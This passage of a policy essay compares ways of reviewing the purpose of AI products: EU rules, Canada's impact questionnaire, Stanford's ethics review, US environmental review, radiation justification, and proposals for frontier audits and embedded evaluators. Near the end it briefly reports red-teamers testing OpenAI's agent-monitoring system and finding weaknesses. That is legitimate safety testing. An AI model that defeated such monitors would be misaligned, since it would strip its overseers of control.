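This duty survived the Act's 2026 revision, known as the Digital Omnibus, although ECNL's *AI Omnibus* reports that some companies had wanted to abolish it. High-risk rules were originally due in August 2026, but EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for many systems in Annex III. The rights assessment concerns only systems in that annex, so deployers have until then to comply. The rules for AI in products such as toys and medical devices, for which the Act does not require a rights assessment, apply from 2 August 2028.

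EDRi and ECNL, which both campaign for digital and civil rights, differ over another change. Deployers can now refer to their data protection impact assessment, which EU privacy law already requires for risky uses of personal data, instead of repeating its material in the rights assessment. EDRi worries that deployers could use this as a shortcut and assess only privacy. ECNL had recommended allowing such references, but stresses that deployers must still assess all the affected rights.

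The older assessment, under EU privacy law, is in one way more demanding about purpose. An organisation has to consider whether its use of personal data is necessary and proportionate to its purposes. A school that took this seriously might find that the chatbot did not need to store months of children's conversations. Even so, the school would be judging its use of data without judging the purposes themselves.

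### Purposes that the EU has banned

The Act also bans a short list of practices, for which legislators made the judgement they otherwise leave to providers. These include some forms of social scoring, most attempts to infer people's emotions at work or school, and the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases. Clearview's perfect accuracy score would not be a defence against the scraping ban.

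The Digital Omnibus added another ban, which IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI* describes as covering AI systems that generate intimate material without consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026 and mainly targets "nudification" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a fake nude.

Under the Act's ordinary risk management, the maker of such an app would study how it could go wrong. For instance, hackers might steal the uploaded photographs, or the age checks might fail. The maker could fix all of these problems, and the app would still do to its victims what it was built to do. The ban makes those tests irrelevant, and Mökander and colleagues' functionality audit would do the same if it found that an application's purpose was illegal.

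Legislators are also better placed than auditors to make this kind of decision. Whether people may sell software that makes fake nude images of strangers is largely a value judgement, and voters can remove politicians who get it wrong. But legislators act slowly and can ban only what they can define and agree on. The nudification ban, for example, does not address the dependence that OpenAI's council feared adult mode would cause.

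A developer can also avoid a ban that depends on the product's stated purpose. Many general image generators could be used to undress someone in a photograph, though few companies would list this as a purpose. The Act addresses a similar difficulty in its ban on exploiting people's vulnerabilities, including those due to age. That ban covers systems with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting someone's behaviour in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The tutoring company could not defend itself by saying that it only meant to teach mathematics. A regulator would still have to show that long sessions were reasonably likely to harm pupils significantly, which would probably be hard.

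### Acceptable risk in the Code of Practice

The idea of an intended purpose works poorly for the models behind ChatGPT or Claude, which people use for thousands of things. The Act has separate rules for these general-purpose models, and stricter ones for the most capable, which it treats as posing "systemic risk". In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that developers can follow to show that they comply. The legal duties apply whether or not a developer signs it.

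The Code's safety and security chapter requires a developer to set out in advance how it will decide whether a systemic risk is acceptable, and to justify its method. The developer normally defines tiers of risk based on what a model can do, and leaves a safety margin for error. It must always consider four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and large-scale harmful manipulation of people.

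On this basis, the developer decides whether to continue developing, release or use the model. If a risk is unacceptable, the developer must take suitable measures, such as adding safeguards and reassessing the model, restricting it, or not releasing it. If it proceeds, it must explain why in a report to the Commission's AI Office.

This comes closer to questioning a premise than anything in the Accord, because a developer that follows the Code has to treat stopping as a possible outcome. Anthropic's argument that others will build such models anyway would not by itself show that a given model's risks were acceptable. Under the Code, a public authority can also see the developer's standard and object that it is too low. The Act lets the Commission restrict a model or have it withdrawn.

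But the developer writes the criteria and applies them to one model at a time. It could justify each new model as only slightly riskier than the last without ever having to defend its decision to keep building more capable ones.

Outside evaluators have a narrower role. Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks, in addition to their own testing, with two main exceptions. One is for a model that is about as safe as, or safer than, another that has already been through the process. The other is for a developer that has searched properly without finding a suitable evaluator, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. If evaluators report that a model gives real help to someone planning a cyberattack, the developer still decides whether that help is acceptable, subject to the AI Office. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes letting auditors examine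 far more of the company.

### Canada's questions about the reasons for automating

Canada's federal agencies have to justify their plans more directly. The Treasury Board's 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires an agency to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before it uses software to make, or help officials make, administrative decisions about people. The directive does not apply to products that private companies sell to one another or to the public.

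The assessment is an online questionnaire. In 2023, the Treasury Board expanded its questions about the reasons for automation. Officials must select their reasons for automating, from choices such as a backlog of cases, lower costs or better decisions. They describe the needs of the people the programme serves and any trade-offs they considered between those people's interests and the programme's objectives. They must also say whether they considered a process without automation, why they preferred the automated one, and what would happen if they did not deploy the system.

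These questions concern the deployment goal itself. An agency would have to disclose that it only wanted to cut costs, or that it had never considered hiring more staff. Alternatives are also central to environmental review, which is much older.

The difficulty is what happens to the answers. The questionnaire calculates a risk score from the multiple-choice answers, as a percentage of the maximum, and turns it into one of four impact levels:

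| Score | Impact level | Expected effect of the decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0–25% | I | Little or none |
| 26–50% | II | Moderate |
| 51–75% | III | High |
| 76–100% | IV | Very high |

A written explanation cannot change this score, so an agency that thoughtfully explains why it rejected the alternatives gets the same points as one that writes a single vague sentence.

The agency gets separate points for safeguards such as consulting experts and testing its data for bias. If it earns at least 80% of the available points, the tool reduces the system's risk score by 15%. A system with a risk score of 56% would be in level III, but enough safeguards would lower its score to 47.6% (56 × 0.85), which is in level II. Under the directive as it stood after the 2023 revision, a person had to make the final decision at level III but not at level II, so implementing a system well could allow an agency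 to automate the final decision.

No answer in the questionnaire stops a project, but a high score leads to stricter conditions. Under the 2023 text, a level III system needed approval from the agency's deputy head and a level IV system needed approval from the Treasury Board, and either could refuse. The need for approval depends on how much harm a system could do, not on whether the agency has a good reason for wanting it. A pointless system with little effect on anyone would go through without this approval.

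In 2022, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada published an assessment of software that sorts temporary visa applications from people abroad. The software can find a routine applicant eligible without an officer's involvement. It cannot refuse anyone, and an officer still decides whether the person may enter the country. The department placed the software in level II.

That level seems reasonable for software that can only approve applications, although applicants it does not approve automatically may wait longer than those it does. But the assessment came too late to test the premise much, because the department had been using such software on applications from China and India since 2018, and by 2022 officials were no longer deciding from scratch whether to automate. The assessment also predates the fuller questions about alternatives.

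The questions about an agency's reasons matter in practice mainly because agencies have to publish their completed assessments. An immigration lawyer who thinks the department should have hired more officers can read its stated reasons and dispute them in public, without needing a leak or a lawsuit to learn them.

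## Reviews that control money or permission

A review that must happen before a project can begin is harder to ignore than a published questionnaire. Stanford University withholds some AI research grants until the researchers complete an ethics review. US environmental law requires federal agencies to study alternatives before approving an airport or a dam. In Britain, ministers decide whether a new use of radiation is worth having before anyone may adopt it.

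### What human-subjects boards leave out

American universities have long had institutional review boards (IRBs) that can stop research involving people. Researchers may not collect data until an IRB approves their plans. But under the federal rules, an IRB "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy.

SACHRP, a committee that advises the US health department on these rules, illustrates the limit in *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022). Its example is a study of aggression in the younger brothers of teenagers who have committed offences. A board may ask whether the study would stigmatise the families, because the research would directly cause that harm. It is not allowed to ask whether officials might later use the results to put such families under surveillance. SACHRP finds this boundary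 useful because the later harms are speculative and depend on other people's decisions.

The boundary excludes much of what worries people about AI. According to Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, a computer scientist who improves facial recognition may never experiment on a person, and many boards decline to review such work. Even if a board did review it, the mass surveillance the software might enable would be a long-range effect. Some organisations have therefore set up ethics bodies outside the IRB system. *Human participants in AI research* (2023) lists those of Microsoft Research, Google DeepMind and Stanford.

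### Stanford's condition for a grant

Stanford's Ethics and Society Review began in 2020. It works with the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), which runs grant competitions for researchers at the university. A proposal goes through these steps:

1. The researchers attach a statement, about a page long for a small grant, on the risks their work poses to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. They give principles for reducing those risks and explain how their design follows them.
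2. HAI judges the proposals on academic merit and forwards the ones it wants to fund.
3. At least two members of a faculty panel read each proposal. One knows the field and the other brings a different perspective. They rate their concern from 1 to 5 and write comments.
4. The panel meets to discuss the most worrying proposals. It clears some proposals at once and asks the other researchers to respond.
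5. Those researchers answer the criticisms and commit to specific measures, sometimes over several rounds.
6. The panel sends HAI its recommendation, and HAI releases the money.

The review comes early, when a team can still change its plans. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) describes a check at NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, that came after the research was finished. In 2020 the conference sent 13 papers with strong technical reviews to ethics advisers. It rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the researchers revised their discussion of the work's impact or removed problematic data.

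The organisers of the Stanford review want to improve projects and rarely want to stop them. The instructions for applicants, the *Ethics and Society Review (ESR) Statement*, describe the goal as acting "as a coach, not a reviewer". In early statements, researchers often named a harm and then argued that it was unlikely, so the organisers began to require specific measures against each harm. The panel can recommend against a grant but cannot veto it. If the panel and the researchers cannot agree, HAI's leadership makes the final decision.

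### Results of the first year

In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It sent back all six large proposals and 10 (29%) of the 35 smaller "seed" proposals. It eventually supported all 41.

Bernstein and colleagues then surveyed the leaders of the 35 seed projects, and 23 replied. Of these, 58% said the review had influenced the design of their research. Because so few replied, Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* gives a wide 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77%. All were willing to go through the review again, although 37% of those whose proposals had passed immediately would do so only if HAI required it. Some researchers had applied to the programme partly because of the ethics review, so the group may have been unusually sympathetic to it.

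The panel's comments are better evidence that it contributed something. In 26 of the 35 seed proposals, panellists raised a risk that the researchers had not mentioned. Researchers working alone can miss a lot. Prunkl and colleagues describe a British experiment in which nanoscience researchers applying for a grant had to list the possible risks of their work. None discussed future effects on society, and most wrote about fairly minor matters such as laboratory safety.

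### Whether the panel questioned a project's aim

In one of the large Stanford projects, which resembled the tutoring company's product, six professors planned to build AI tutors and test them online and in schools. The panel asked whether schools would use the research to justify replacing teachers, and whether the data would represent pupils from varied backgrounds. It also worried that a system designed to maximise long-term engagement might focus on the pupils who were easiest to keep and neglect those most likely to drop out.

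The point about replacing teachers concerned the deployment goal. The researchers had written that their tutors would help teachers have more impact, and would teach alone only where no human was available. The panel asked what in the design would ensure this. The researchers cited evidence that teachers were among the workers least likely to lose their jobs to AI, and committed to designing for a classroom with a teacher present. The panel accepted the reply, which gave it a firmer commitment about how people would use the tutors. Bernstein and colleagues do not report anyone asking whether the tutors were worth building.

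A second project aimed to sense stress in people at work, which an employer could use to spy on staff. The panel asked for specific protections. After meeting one of the panel's chairs, the researchers promised that every paper they published would explain their design's privacy features and why they mattered. These explanations might influence other engineers, but they would not stop a company from selling a version without those features.

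The clearest change of aim came from a team studying well-being in buildings. One of its engineers told interviewers that the panel's "pretty strong reaction" had made the team rethink, and that they might now make privacy the main research question and treat buildings as one application. Only four of the 16 people interviewed could name a concrete change they had made because of the review, and two of those changes were significant. Another researcher could not act on the panel's advice because their team had already collected its data.

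Panel members disagreed about how forceful to be, and at least one wanted to veto several projects. Eleven of the researchers interviewed thought the panel should be able to reject an especially problematic proposal, although five of them strongly preferred that it first try to improve the project. Some engineers were wary, and one feared that HAI would end up funding research on a combined score for scientific merit and social good. A medical researcher asked how much authority the panel should have if it faced no consequences when a project it had approved turned out to be harmful.

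### The review since 2021

The Stanford review has continued and grown. Stanford HAI (2024) reported in a letter to the US National Science Foundation that the review had covered more than 160 proposals and over $67 million in research funding. Bias was a risk in 80% of the projects, deliberate misuse in 61% and worsening inequality in 60%.

According to the letter, when no feasible safeguard is enough, the panel explains to the researchers why it thinks the benefits do not outweigh the risks, and then informs the funder. This is a judgement on the whole project, including its purpose. The signatories do not say how often the panel has reached this conclusion or whether HAI has ever refused a grant because of it.

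In one of the signatories' examples, researchers wanted to build software that predicts whether a new chemical is toxic, and realised that someone could use it to design poisons. They offered to publicise its intended uses and monitor how people used it. The panel encouraged them to do more, so they consulted policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, and found the existing guidance inadequate. They returned to the panel voluntarily, which led the organisers to develop a framework for dealing with misuse of AI in biomedicine. As the signatories describe it, the discussion was about safeguards, although the risk of misuse was also a reason to ask whether the software should be built.

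Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants* offers about 25 grants of up to $75,000. It still requires the ethics statement and lists the review's recommendation as one of seven selection criteria. The Stanford Daily had earlier reported that the review was not meant to determine whether HAI should fund a proposal. Under the 2026 terms, an objection could presumably count against a project, as could weak novelty or intellectual merit.

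### Holding back resources inside a company

To copy this arrangement, an AI company would need to let reviewers withhold something its staff want. Bernstein and colleagues suggest withholding permission to hire employees or interns. At a frontier developer, withholding computing time would probably be more effective. Before getting any engineers, the tutoring company's designers would have to describe what might go wrong if their chatbot succeeded. Reviewers could then object to charging by the minute before anyone had built a product or signed a contract with a school.

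But the final decision would probably belong to the chief executive, who may already be committed to the product, as Altman was to adult mode. HAI, by contrast, does not depend on the income from any one project. The Stanford review's organisers argue that it does not threaten academic freedom because their researchers can seek funding elsewhere. A frontier developer could also avoid the condition by seeking other funding, unless all its likely investors imposed it.

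The Stanford panel also examines each project separately. It can ask how an AI tutor will affect teachers, but it has no say in whether HAI should promote AI in education, one of the institute's priorities for 2026.

### The duty to consider alternatives

Environmental review addresses more directly whether a project is needed. Under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) of 1969, a US federal agency must publish an environmental impact statement before taking a major action with significant effects on the environment. Such actions include approving a project proposed by a city or company. The agency must discuss alternatives, including taking no action. For a new runway, it must therefore describe what would happen without the runway as well as how it will limit the noise.

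The agency defines the purpose of the action before choosing the alternatives. In *Citizens Against Burlington, Inc. v. James B. Busey IV* (1991), the D.C. Circuit wrote that the "goals of an action delimit the universe of the action's reasonable alternatives." It gave the example of a nuclear reactor in Vernon, Vermont. A reactor in northern New York might do just as well if the purpose is to supply energy to New England, but not if the purpose is also to create jobs in Vernon.

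An agency could abuse this by writing a purpose that only its preferred project can serve. The court said an agency may not define its objectives in such unreasonably narrow terms that the impact statement becomes "a foreordained formality". But it accepted a purpose that left only one project to study in detail.

### An airport in Toledo

Burlington Air Express, a cargo airline based at the airport in Fort Wayne, Indiana, wanted a new hub. It examined 17 sites in four states and chose Toledo, Ohio. The local port authority expected the hub to create about 1,000 jobs and asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to approve an expansion of Toledo's airport. Nearby residents formed a group to oppose the expansion.

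The FAA described five alternatives, including other airports, but studied only two in depth: approving the expansion and doing nothing. It had defined its goal as helping to launch a cargo hub in Toledo to boost the city's economy. An airport in another state could not meet that goal, however suitable it was for cargo.

The court upheld this approach. Judge Clarence Thomas wrote that an agency should consider the applicant's needs and goals, and that Congress did not expect it to choose those goals for the applicant. Congress had also left the location of airline hubs to the market.

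Judge James Buckley dissented. He thought that Toledo might well be the only suitable site but that nobody could know, because the FAA had accepted Burlington's "Toledo-or-bust" position without checking it. Burlington's consultants had written a confidential report on the possible sites, which the FAA did not summarise and may not have seen. The consultants recommended Toledo as a business judgement and did not claim that it was the only feasible site. In April 1990, a month before the FAA published its final statement, Fort Wayne told Burlington that it could probably offer similar financing. The FAA later asked Burlington about this and accepted its answer that it had no viable alternative to Toledo.

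Buckley also criticised the FAA's analysis of doing nothing. The FAA counted the jobs that Toledo would forgo, but Burlington would have kept those jobs in Fort Wayne or moved them to another city. Burlington's payroll was $8 million in Fort Wayne and would start at $9 million in Toledo, so most of Toledo's gain would be Fort Wayne's loss. By considering only Toledo, the FAA greatly overstated the loss that refusal would cause.

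The review's independence was also in question because the port authority had chosen the consulting firm that wrote the impact statement, although the rules required the FAA to choose it. The firm was also working on a noise study for the port authority and had failed to disclose whether it had an interest in the project. The court ordered the FAA to obtain the missing disclosure but let construction continue.

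Kirsch and Rippy (1991) tried to limit the effect of the decision by proposing an interpretation that would reconcile it with the existing regulations and earlier cases on the scope of alternatives.

### A reservoir in Illinois

Six years later another appeals court, the Seventh Circuit, examined a project's purpose more strictly. In 1989, according to Munson's *Simmons v. United States Army Corps of Engineers*, the city of Marion, Illinois, asked the Army Corps of Engineers for permission to dam a creek. The reservoir would supply water to the city and a neighbouring water district. Marion and the Corps defined the project's purpose as supplying the two from a single source, which ruled out the obvious alternative of finding a separate source for each.

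The court held that the Corps had violated NEPA by failing to consider alternatives to a single source, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Simmons v. Corps of Eng'rs* (1997). Lexplug's brief of the same case gives the rule that an agency must define the underlying purpose itself and cannot simply adopt an applicant's self-serving definition.

The Seventh Circuit ruled in 1986 that agencies should compare different ways of achieving a project's "general goal". The D.C. Circuit later rejected that rule in the Toledo case, asking who would distinguish a general goal from a specific one. That distinction is difficult to draw. Supplying water is a more general goal than supplying two places from one reservoir, but protecting people's health is more general still, and a new hospital would serve that goal too.

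The Illinois case suggests that a reviewer can ask the applicant to defend any restriction in the stated purpose that nobody has justified, such as a single source of water. She can do this without finding the correct level of generality. If the tutoring company said that its purpose was to provide mathematics help paid for by the minute, she would ask why the payment method belonged in the purpose.

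### Changes to the law since 2023

Since Congress amended NEPA in 2023, agencies must consider a reasonable range of feasible alternatives that meet the proposal's purpose and need, and must analyse any environmental harm from taking no action. The amendment confirms that agencies must compare the proposal with doing nothing, but it also ties the other alternatives to the stated purpose, much as the D.C. Circuit did. Applicants may now prepare the impact statement themselves under the agency's supervision. In 2025 the White House council withdrew the NEPA rules it had issued for all agencies, so agencies now rely on the statute and their own procedures.

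The Supreme Court also made these reviews harder to challenge in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah, and the D.C. Circuit had faulted its review for not adequately examining the extra drilling and refining the line would encourage. The Supreme Court reversed that decision, holding that the board did not have to study the effects of those separate projects and that courts should defer substantially to agencies on the scope and detail of their reviews. The dispute was about effects, not alternatives, but courts that follow the ruling will probably also be slower to question how an agency defines a project's purpose.

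NEPA has never required an agency to choose the least harmful option. An agency may approve even the most harmful one if it has compared the options fully and honestly and considered their consequences.

### An impact statement for an AI model

An AI developer with a similar duty would have to state its product's purpose and compare the product with other ways of achieving it. If the tutoring company's purpose was to help pupils who had fallen behind in mathematics, the alternatives would include charging schools a fixed fee, training more human tutors, and not launching the product. The company would have to publish the comparison, and parents and teachers could comment on it before the launch.

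If a review had to consider the option of doing nothing, it would have to examine a frontier developer's strategic commitments. Anthropic, for example, claims that others would build powerful AI anyway. It would have to turn that claim into a prediction of what would happen if it did not train its next model, and publish its evidence about competitors. Buckley's point about Fort Wayne would also apply. If a rival would soon release a similar model, some of the benefits and harms of Anthropic's model would occur without it, so neither Anthropic nor its critics could count them all as effects of training it.

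Several writers on AI have used environmental review as a model. Bernstein and colleagues mention it as an example of the institutional structures computing lacks. The AI Now Institute drew on it in 2018 when it proposed algorithmic impact assessments for public agencies. Under the proposal, people could challenge an assessment before an agency adopted a system. The law professor Andrew Selbst, in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), hopes such assessments would make companies consider harms early and leave records policymakers could learn from. But he warns that companies may interpret the duty in ways that suit their business and protect them from liability.

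The comparison fails in some important respects. NEPA applies to actions by federal agencies, and it covered the Toledo expansion only because the airport needed the FAA's approval. A US company generally needs no federal permit to release a chatbot, so a similar review would have no permit decision to inform. Agencies also have established methods for predicting some environmental effects. The FAA could estimate the noise around Toledo's airport in decibels, though residents thought it should also have estimated how many people the planes would wake. There is no comparable unit for the skills that pupils might lose by relying on a chatbot. An impact statement can also take years, while a developer may replace its model within months.

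### Justification in radiation protection

NEPA lets an agency approve a project after a fair comparison even if the project does more harm than good. Radiation protection has a principle, called justification, that rules this out. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose recommendations form the basis of most countries' rules, holds that any decision to introduce a new source of exposure should do more good than harm. Optimisation, which means keeping doses as low as reasonably achievable, applies only to practices that pass this test. There are also limits on the dose any one person may receive.

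Until the mid-twentieth century, many shoe shops had X-ray machines that showed customers how well their shoes fitted. Better shielding would have reduced the dose, but an assistant could check the fit by pressing on the toe of the shoe, so even a small dose was hard to justify. European law treats some other uses of radiation as never justified, such as adding radioactive material to toys or jewellery.

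The commission's test is less demanding than NEPA in one way, since it requires only a net benefit. The commission leaves the search for the best alternative to others because it considers that search beyond the expertise of radiation protection authorities. A nuclear power station could therefore pass even if wind turbines would do more good.

### Britain's decision on the EPR

British regulations from 2004 require the government to decide whether the economic, social or other benefits of each new "class or type of practice" outweigh the harm to health. No one may adopt an unjustified practice, so the government can veto a whole kind of activity.

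In October 2010 the energy secretary, Chris Huhne, decided that generating electricity with the EPR, a reactor designed by the French company Areva, was justified. The Nuclear Industry Association, a trade body, had applied for the decision. Huhne concluded that the reactor would help provide secure, low-carbon electricity, and that these benefits outweighed a small risk to health. The nuclear regulators were separately examining the design's safety, and gave it final approval in December 2012. A company that wanted to build an EPR also needed permission for each site.

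The decision shows that a public authority can judge the purpose of a technology separately from its safety. But it was not a very independent test of the premise. The previous government had concluded in 2008 that energy companies should be free to build new nuclear power stations, and Huhne's own government had agreed to let them do so if they received no public subsidy. To reject the EPR, he would have had to go against that policy.

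### Whether AI could have a justification test

Under the principle, a minister would have to decide whether chatbots that teach children mathematics do more good than harm before anyone tested the tutoring company's content filter. The company would need evidence that pupils learn from such chatbots, and would have to weigh that benefit against the dependence the chatbots might cause. Mökander and colleagues' functionality audit follows a similar order, but its auditor judges one application, while a justification decision covers every company with the same kind of product.

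A government would first have to define the practice. A reactor generates electricity for decades, but a general-purpose model has many uses, from teaching algebra to writing erotica. A decision on "AI models" would be too broad to mean much, and a decision on each use would depend on the purposes that developers chose to declare, which is already a problem with the EU's reliance on "intended purpose". The government might instead treat frontier models as a class, defined by their capabilities. A minister would then have to weigh medical discoveries and cheaper software against cyberattacks and a possible loss of human control.

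Radiation experts can express many kinds of exposure as a dose in sieverts and estimate the risk of cancer from it. They still disagree about the effects of very low doses, but they have decades of data on people who were exposed. Nobody can yet estimate the chance of losing control of an AI model with similar confidence. A minister could still decide, but her decision would depend far more on her own view of the danger.

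Another problem is that the British regulations require no new decision on practices established before they took effect, unless the authority chooses to review them, for example because of new evidence. Under the same rule, companies could keep selling chatbots already in use without the chatbots first having to pass the test.

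## Proposals to widen what AI reviewers may examine

Under a justification test, a minister would decide the question of purpose. Most current proposals for reviewing AI companies instead aim to make audits deeper, more independent or harder to ignore. A few would also let reviewers examine a company's strategy.

### An audit of the whole company

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues published the most detailed proposal. They define a frontier AI audit as using deep access to non-public information to verify a developer's claims about safety and security and to evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards.

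They want auditors to consider the whole company because a correct finding about one system can give a false impression of the rest. They describe four ways this can happen:

- Auditors examine the best-behaved product while the company uses a riskier model internally or supplies one to a particular customer.
- The company changes a filter or gives the model a new tool after the audit, so the findings no longer describe the product.
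- Each component is safe alone but the combination is not. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still contribute to harm when other software strings many of its answers together.
- The company protects its public product well but stores the model itself carelessly, so a thief could run it without any safeguards.

Auditors would study computing hardware and governance as well as models. Records of a company's computing use might reveal a training run it had not mentioned, and interviews might show that staff skip steps that the written policy requires.

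### Four levels of assurance

Audits differ in how much their readers can rely on them, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels. Their cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Length | Main access | What auditors could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Tests of one system and a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
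| 2, moderate | Months | Logs, decision records and interviews across the company | Problems in areas they did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | All models, and any system, process or decision | Extremely sophisticated deception; tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections by several teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

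They recommend level 1 for every frontier developer and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first audits at level 1. METR's 11-week study in 2026 looks closer to level 2, although METR did not test the unreleased models itself. The two highest levels were not yet feasible in January 2026. Level 4 is meant for cases such as checking whether the United States and China are keeping an agreement on AI safety.

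A higher level makes auditors more certain of their answer but does not widen the question.

### Where the audit stops

Suppose a developer's policy allows it to train a more capable model once it has tested its monitoring software. Auditors at level 3 could read the minutes of the decision as soon as managers made it. They would report a failure if the managers had declared the monitoring ready before the tests were finished. If the tests were complete, the auditors would have nothing to report, even if the minutes showed that the company was training the model only because a rival had announced one.

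Brundage and colleagues also limit the audit to harms that can be linked directly to a company's action or inaction. They leave out "structural" risks, such as people gradually losing skills because they rely on AI, though they do not object to audits of these. Auditors of the tutoring company would therefore probably not report that pupils were forgetting long division. A race between developers would also be hard to include, since no single company causes it.

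The design leaves room for questions about premises in two ways. First, auditors have some freedom over criteria. They can choose their own measures, decide what counts as success or failure, and widen an inquiry when they find something unexpected. Where existing rules give too little guidance, experts can write new criteria. An auditor could use these powers to set a limit on unhealthy dependence, find that the tutoring chatbot exceeds it, and name payment by the minute as a cause.

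Auditors could also examine a company's strategy when the company makes a specific safety claim about it, because auditors verify such claims. If Anthropic stated that it had never shortened its safety testing to keep up with a competitor, auditors could compare that claim with its records. But Brundage and colleagues observe that companies' claims are often too vague to verify, and a company has little reason to be precise about whether competition has shortened its testing.

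### Who pays, and what follows a bad result

Today a mixture of charities and AI companies funds the organisations that assess AI. Brundage and colleagues say an auditor's fee must never depend on the result, but they consider this insufficient, because an auditor may still soften a finding in the hope of more work. They list several other ways to pay:

- Insurers could pay for audits of the companies they cover.
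- A regulator could run a common fund.
- An industry body or an independent organisation could collect a levy from all developers.
- Business customers in high-stakes fields could contribute.

They recommend none of these yet, citing a lack of evidence, but they want to see progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. At level 3, they would require someone other than the audited company to provide the money.

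Insurers have good reason to want accurate audits, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. But the losses they care about are those they might have to cover. If payment by the minute harmed children without leading to lawsuits, an insurer could ignore it. Although somebody would still have to choose the auditors, a levy or common fund seems better suited to questions about premises, because the auditor's income would not depend on whether a finding pointed to a financial loss.

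Under this design, auditors could not delay a release. The company's board would receive the full report, and the public would get a summary. Pressure on the company would have to come from others, such as a health service that refuses to buy unaudited AI. Brundage and colleagues also propose an oversight body, modelled on the one that supervises US company auditors. It could withdraw a careless auditor's accreditation, but it would not penalize a developer for a bad product.

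### Ethics boards with legal powers

An ethics board can have a broader mandate than an auditor because it can give advice without measuring anything against a standard. It could advise directors on which research to pursue, how to make money from a model, whether to work with the armed forces and which investors to accept. Any of these choices can be a strategic commitment. But a company risks little by granting such a mandate if it can ignore the advice, so the board's legal form matters more than the range of topics it may consider.

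A board of employees learns quickly what is happening, but managers can dismiss its members. An outside board can be a separate legal body with a contract. Meta chose this form for its Oversight Board, which makes binding decisions about what people may post on Facebook and Instagram. Meta pays several years of funding in advance into a trust, which funds the company that engages the board's members, so it cannot cut off the money right after an unwelcome decision. However, a company that breaks such a contract will usually owe compensation, and a court might not force it to follow the board's ruling.

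Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has rights under company law that give it more direct influence over company strategy than any other body in this section. It holds a special class of shares that lets it elect and remove some of the company's directors, and eventually a majority. Although the trust cannot veto a product, it can use this power to replace directors who approve one.

If the company appoints every new board member, it can undo these protections by slowly changing the board's views without removing anyone. It is safer for a separate committee to choose the first members and for the board to choose their successors. Members should be removable only for misconduct, not for how they voted. The board also needs the right to call its own meetings, and money to hire its own experts, because the company may share information selectively.

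A company that accepted all these terms would give up a good deal of control, which is probably why so few have.

### Evaluators inside the company

In his September 2026 essay on slowing AI development, Amodei proposed that every frontier developer host a permanent team of outside evaluators with access like an employee's. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, the evaluators would report incidents, help assess how models are trained, and check whether a company is "actually following" the practices it claims to follow. They would therefore still judge the company mostly by standards it set itself.

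His plan of 30 November puts the evaluators into a proposed law. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) and InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) describe five rules:

1. Companies assess the risks before they train a model or use it internally, as well as before they release it.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test models, and the government can block unsafe ones.
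3. Evaluators with employee-like access work inside each company.
4. Companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors.
5. The government can stop a company from training or using models above certain levels of capability if its safeguards have not kept pace.

The last two rules would limit how fast companies build more capable models, which is a strategic commitment. Evaluators could then judge that speed against a legal standard as well as the company's policy. But Amodei still treats the larger commitment to developing AI as settled, since he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

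Some of this has begun without a law requiring it. Anthropic gave six METR staff extensive access in October. The same month, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, tried to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. They found several new weaknesses. METR had done a similar exercise at Anthropic in the spring.

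The terms of outside evaluators' access are less settled than the principle. A CNBC report, republished by Formosa Deportiva as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), says that in October nobody had decided how to fund the evaluators, how much they would see or whom they would report to. OpenAI had promised to embed outside assessors and was finalising contracts. It had just dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whoever is right, evaluators rely on employees to tell them where to look, so they will learn less if staff are afraid to talk, even if their contract has not changed.

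According to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by December the companies were still not showing evaluators everything an employee could see, partly to protect their intellectual property.

Reviewers' independence is also in dispute. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an opinion piece in The American Conservative, says that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. If so, Accenture has a contract worth $200 million a year to lose. The article also notes that Open Philanthropy, one of METR's funders, was co-founded by Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and is married to its president. METR has criticized Anthropic's August risk report, which is evidence against the suspicion that this connection has made METR lenient. A subtler danger is that reviewers who spend months among a company's engineers may come to share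 assumptions that nobody there discusses, which are often the company's premises.

There may also be too few evaluators. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, yet its chief executive, Beth Barnes, said it was struggling to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*

### Informing the public about loss of control

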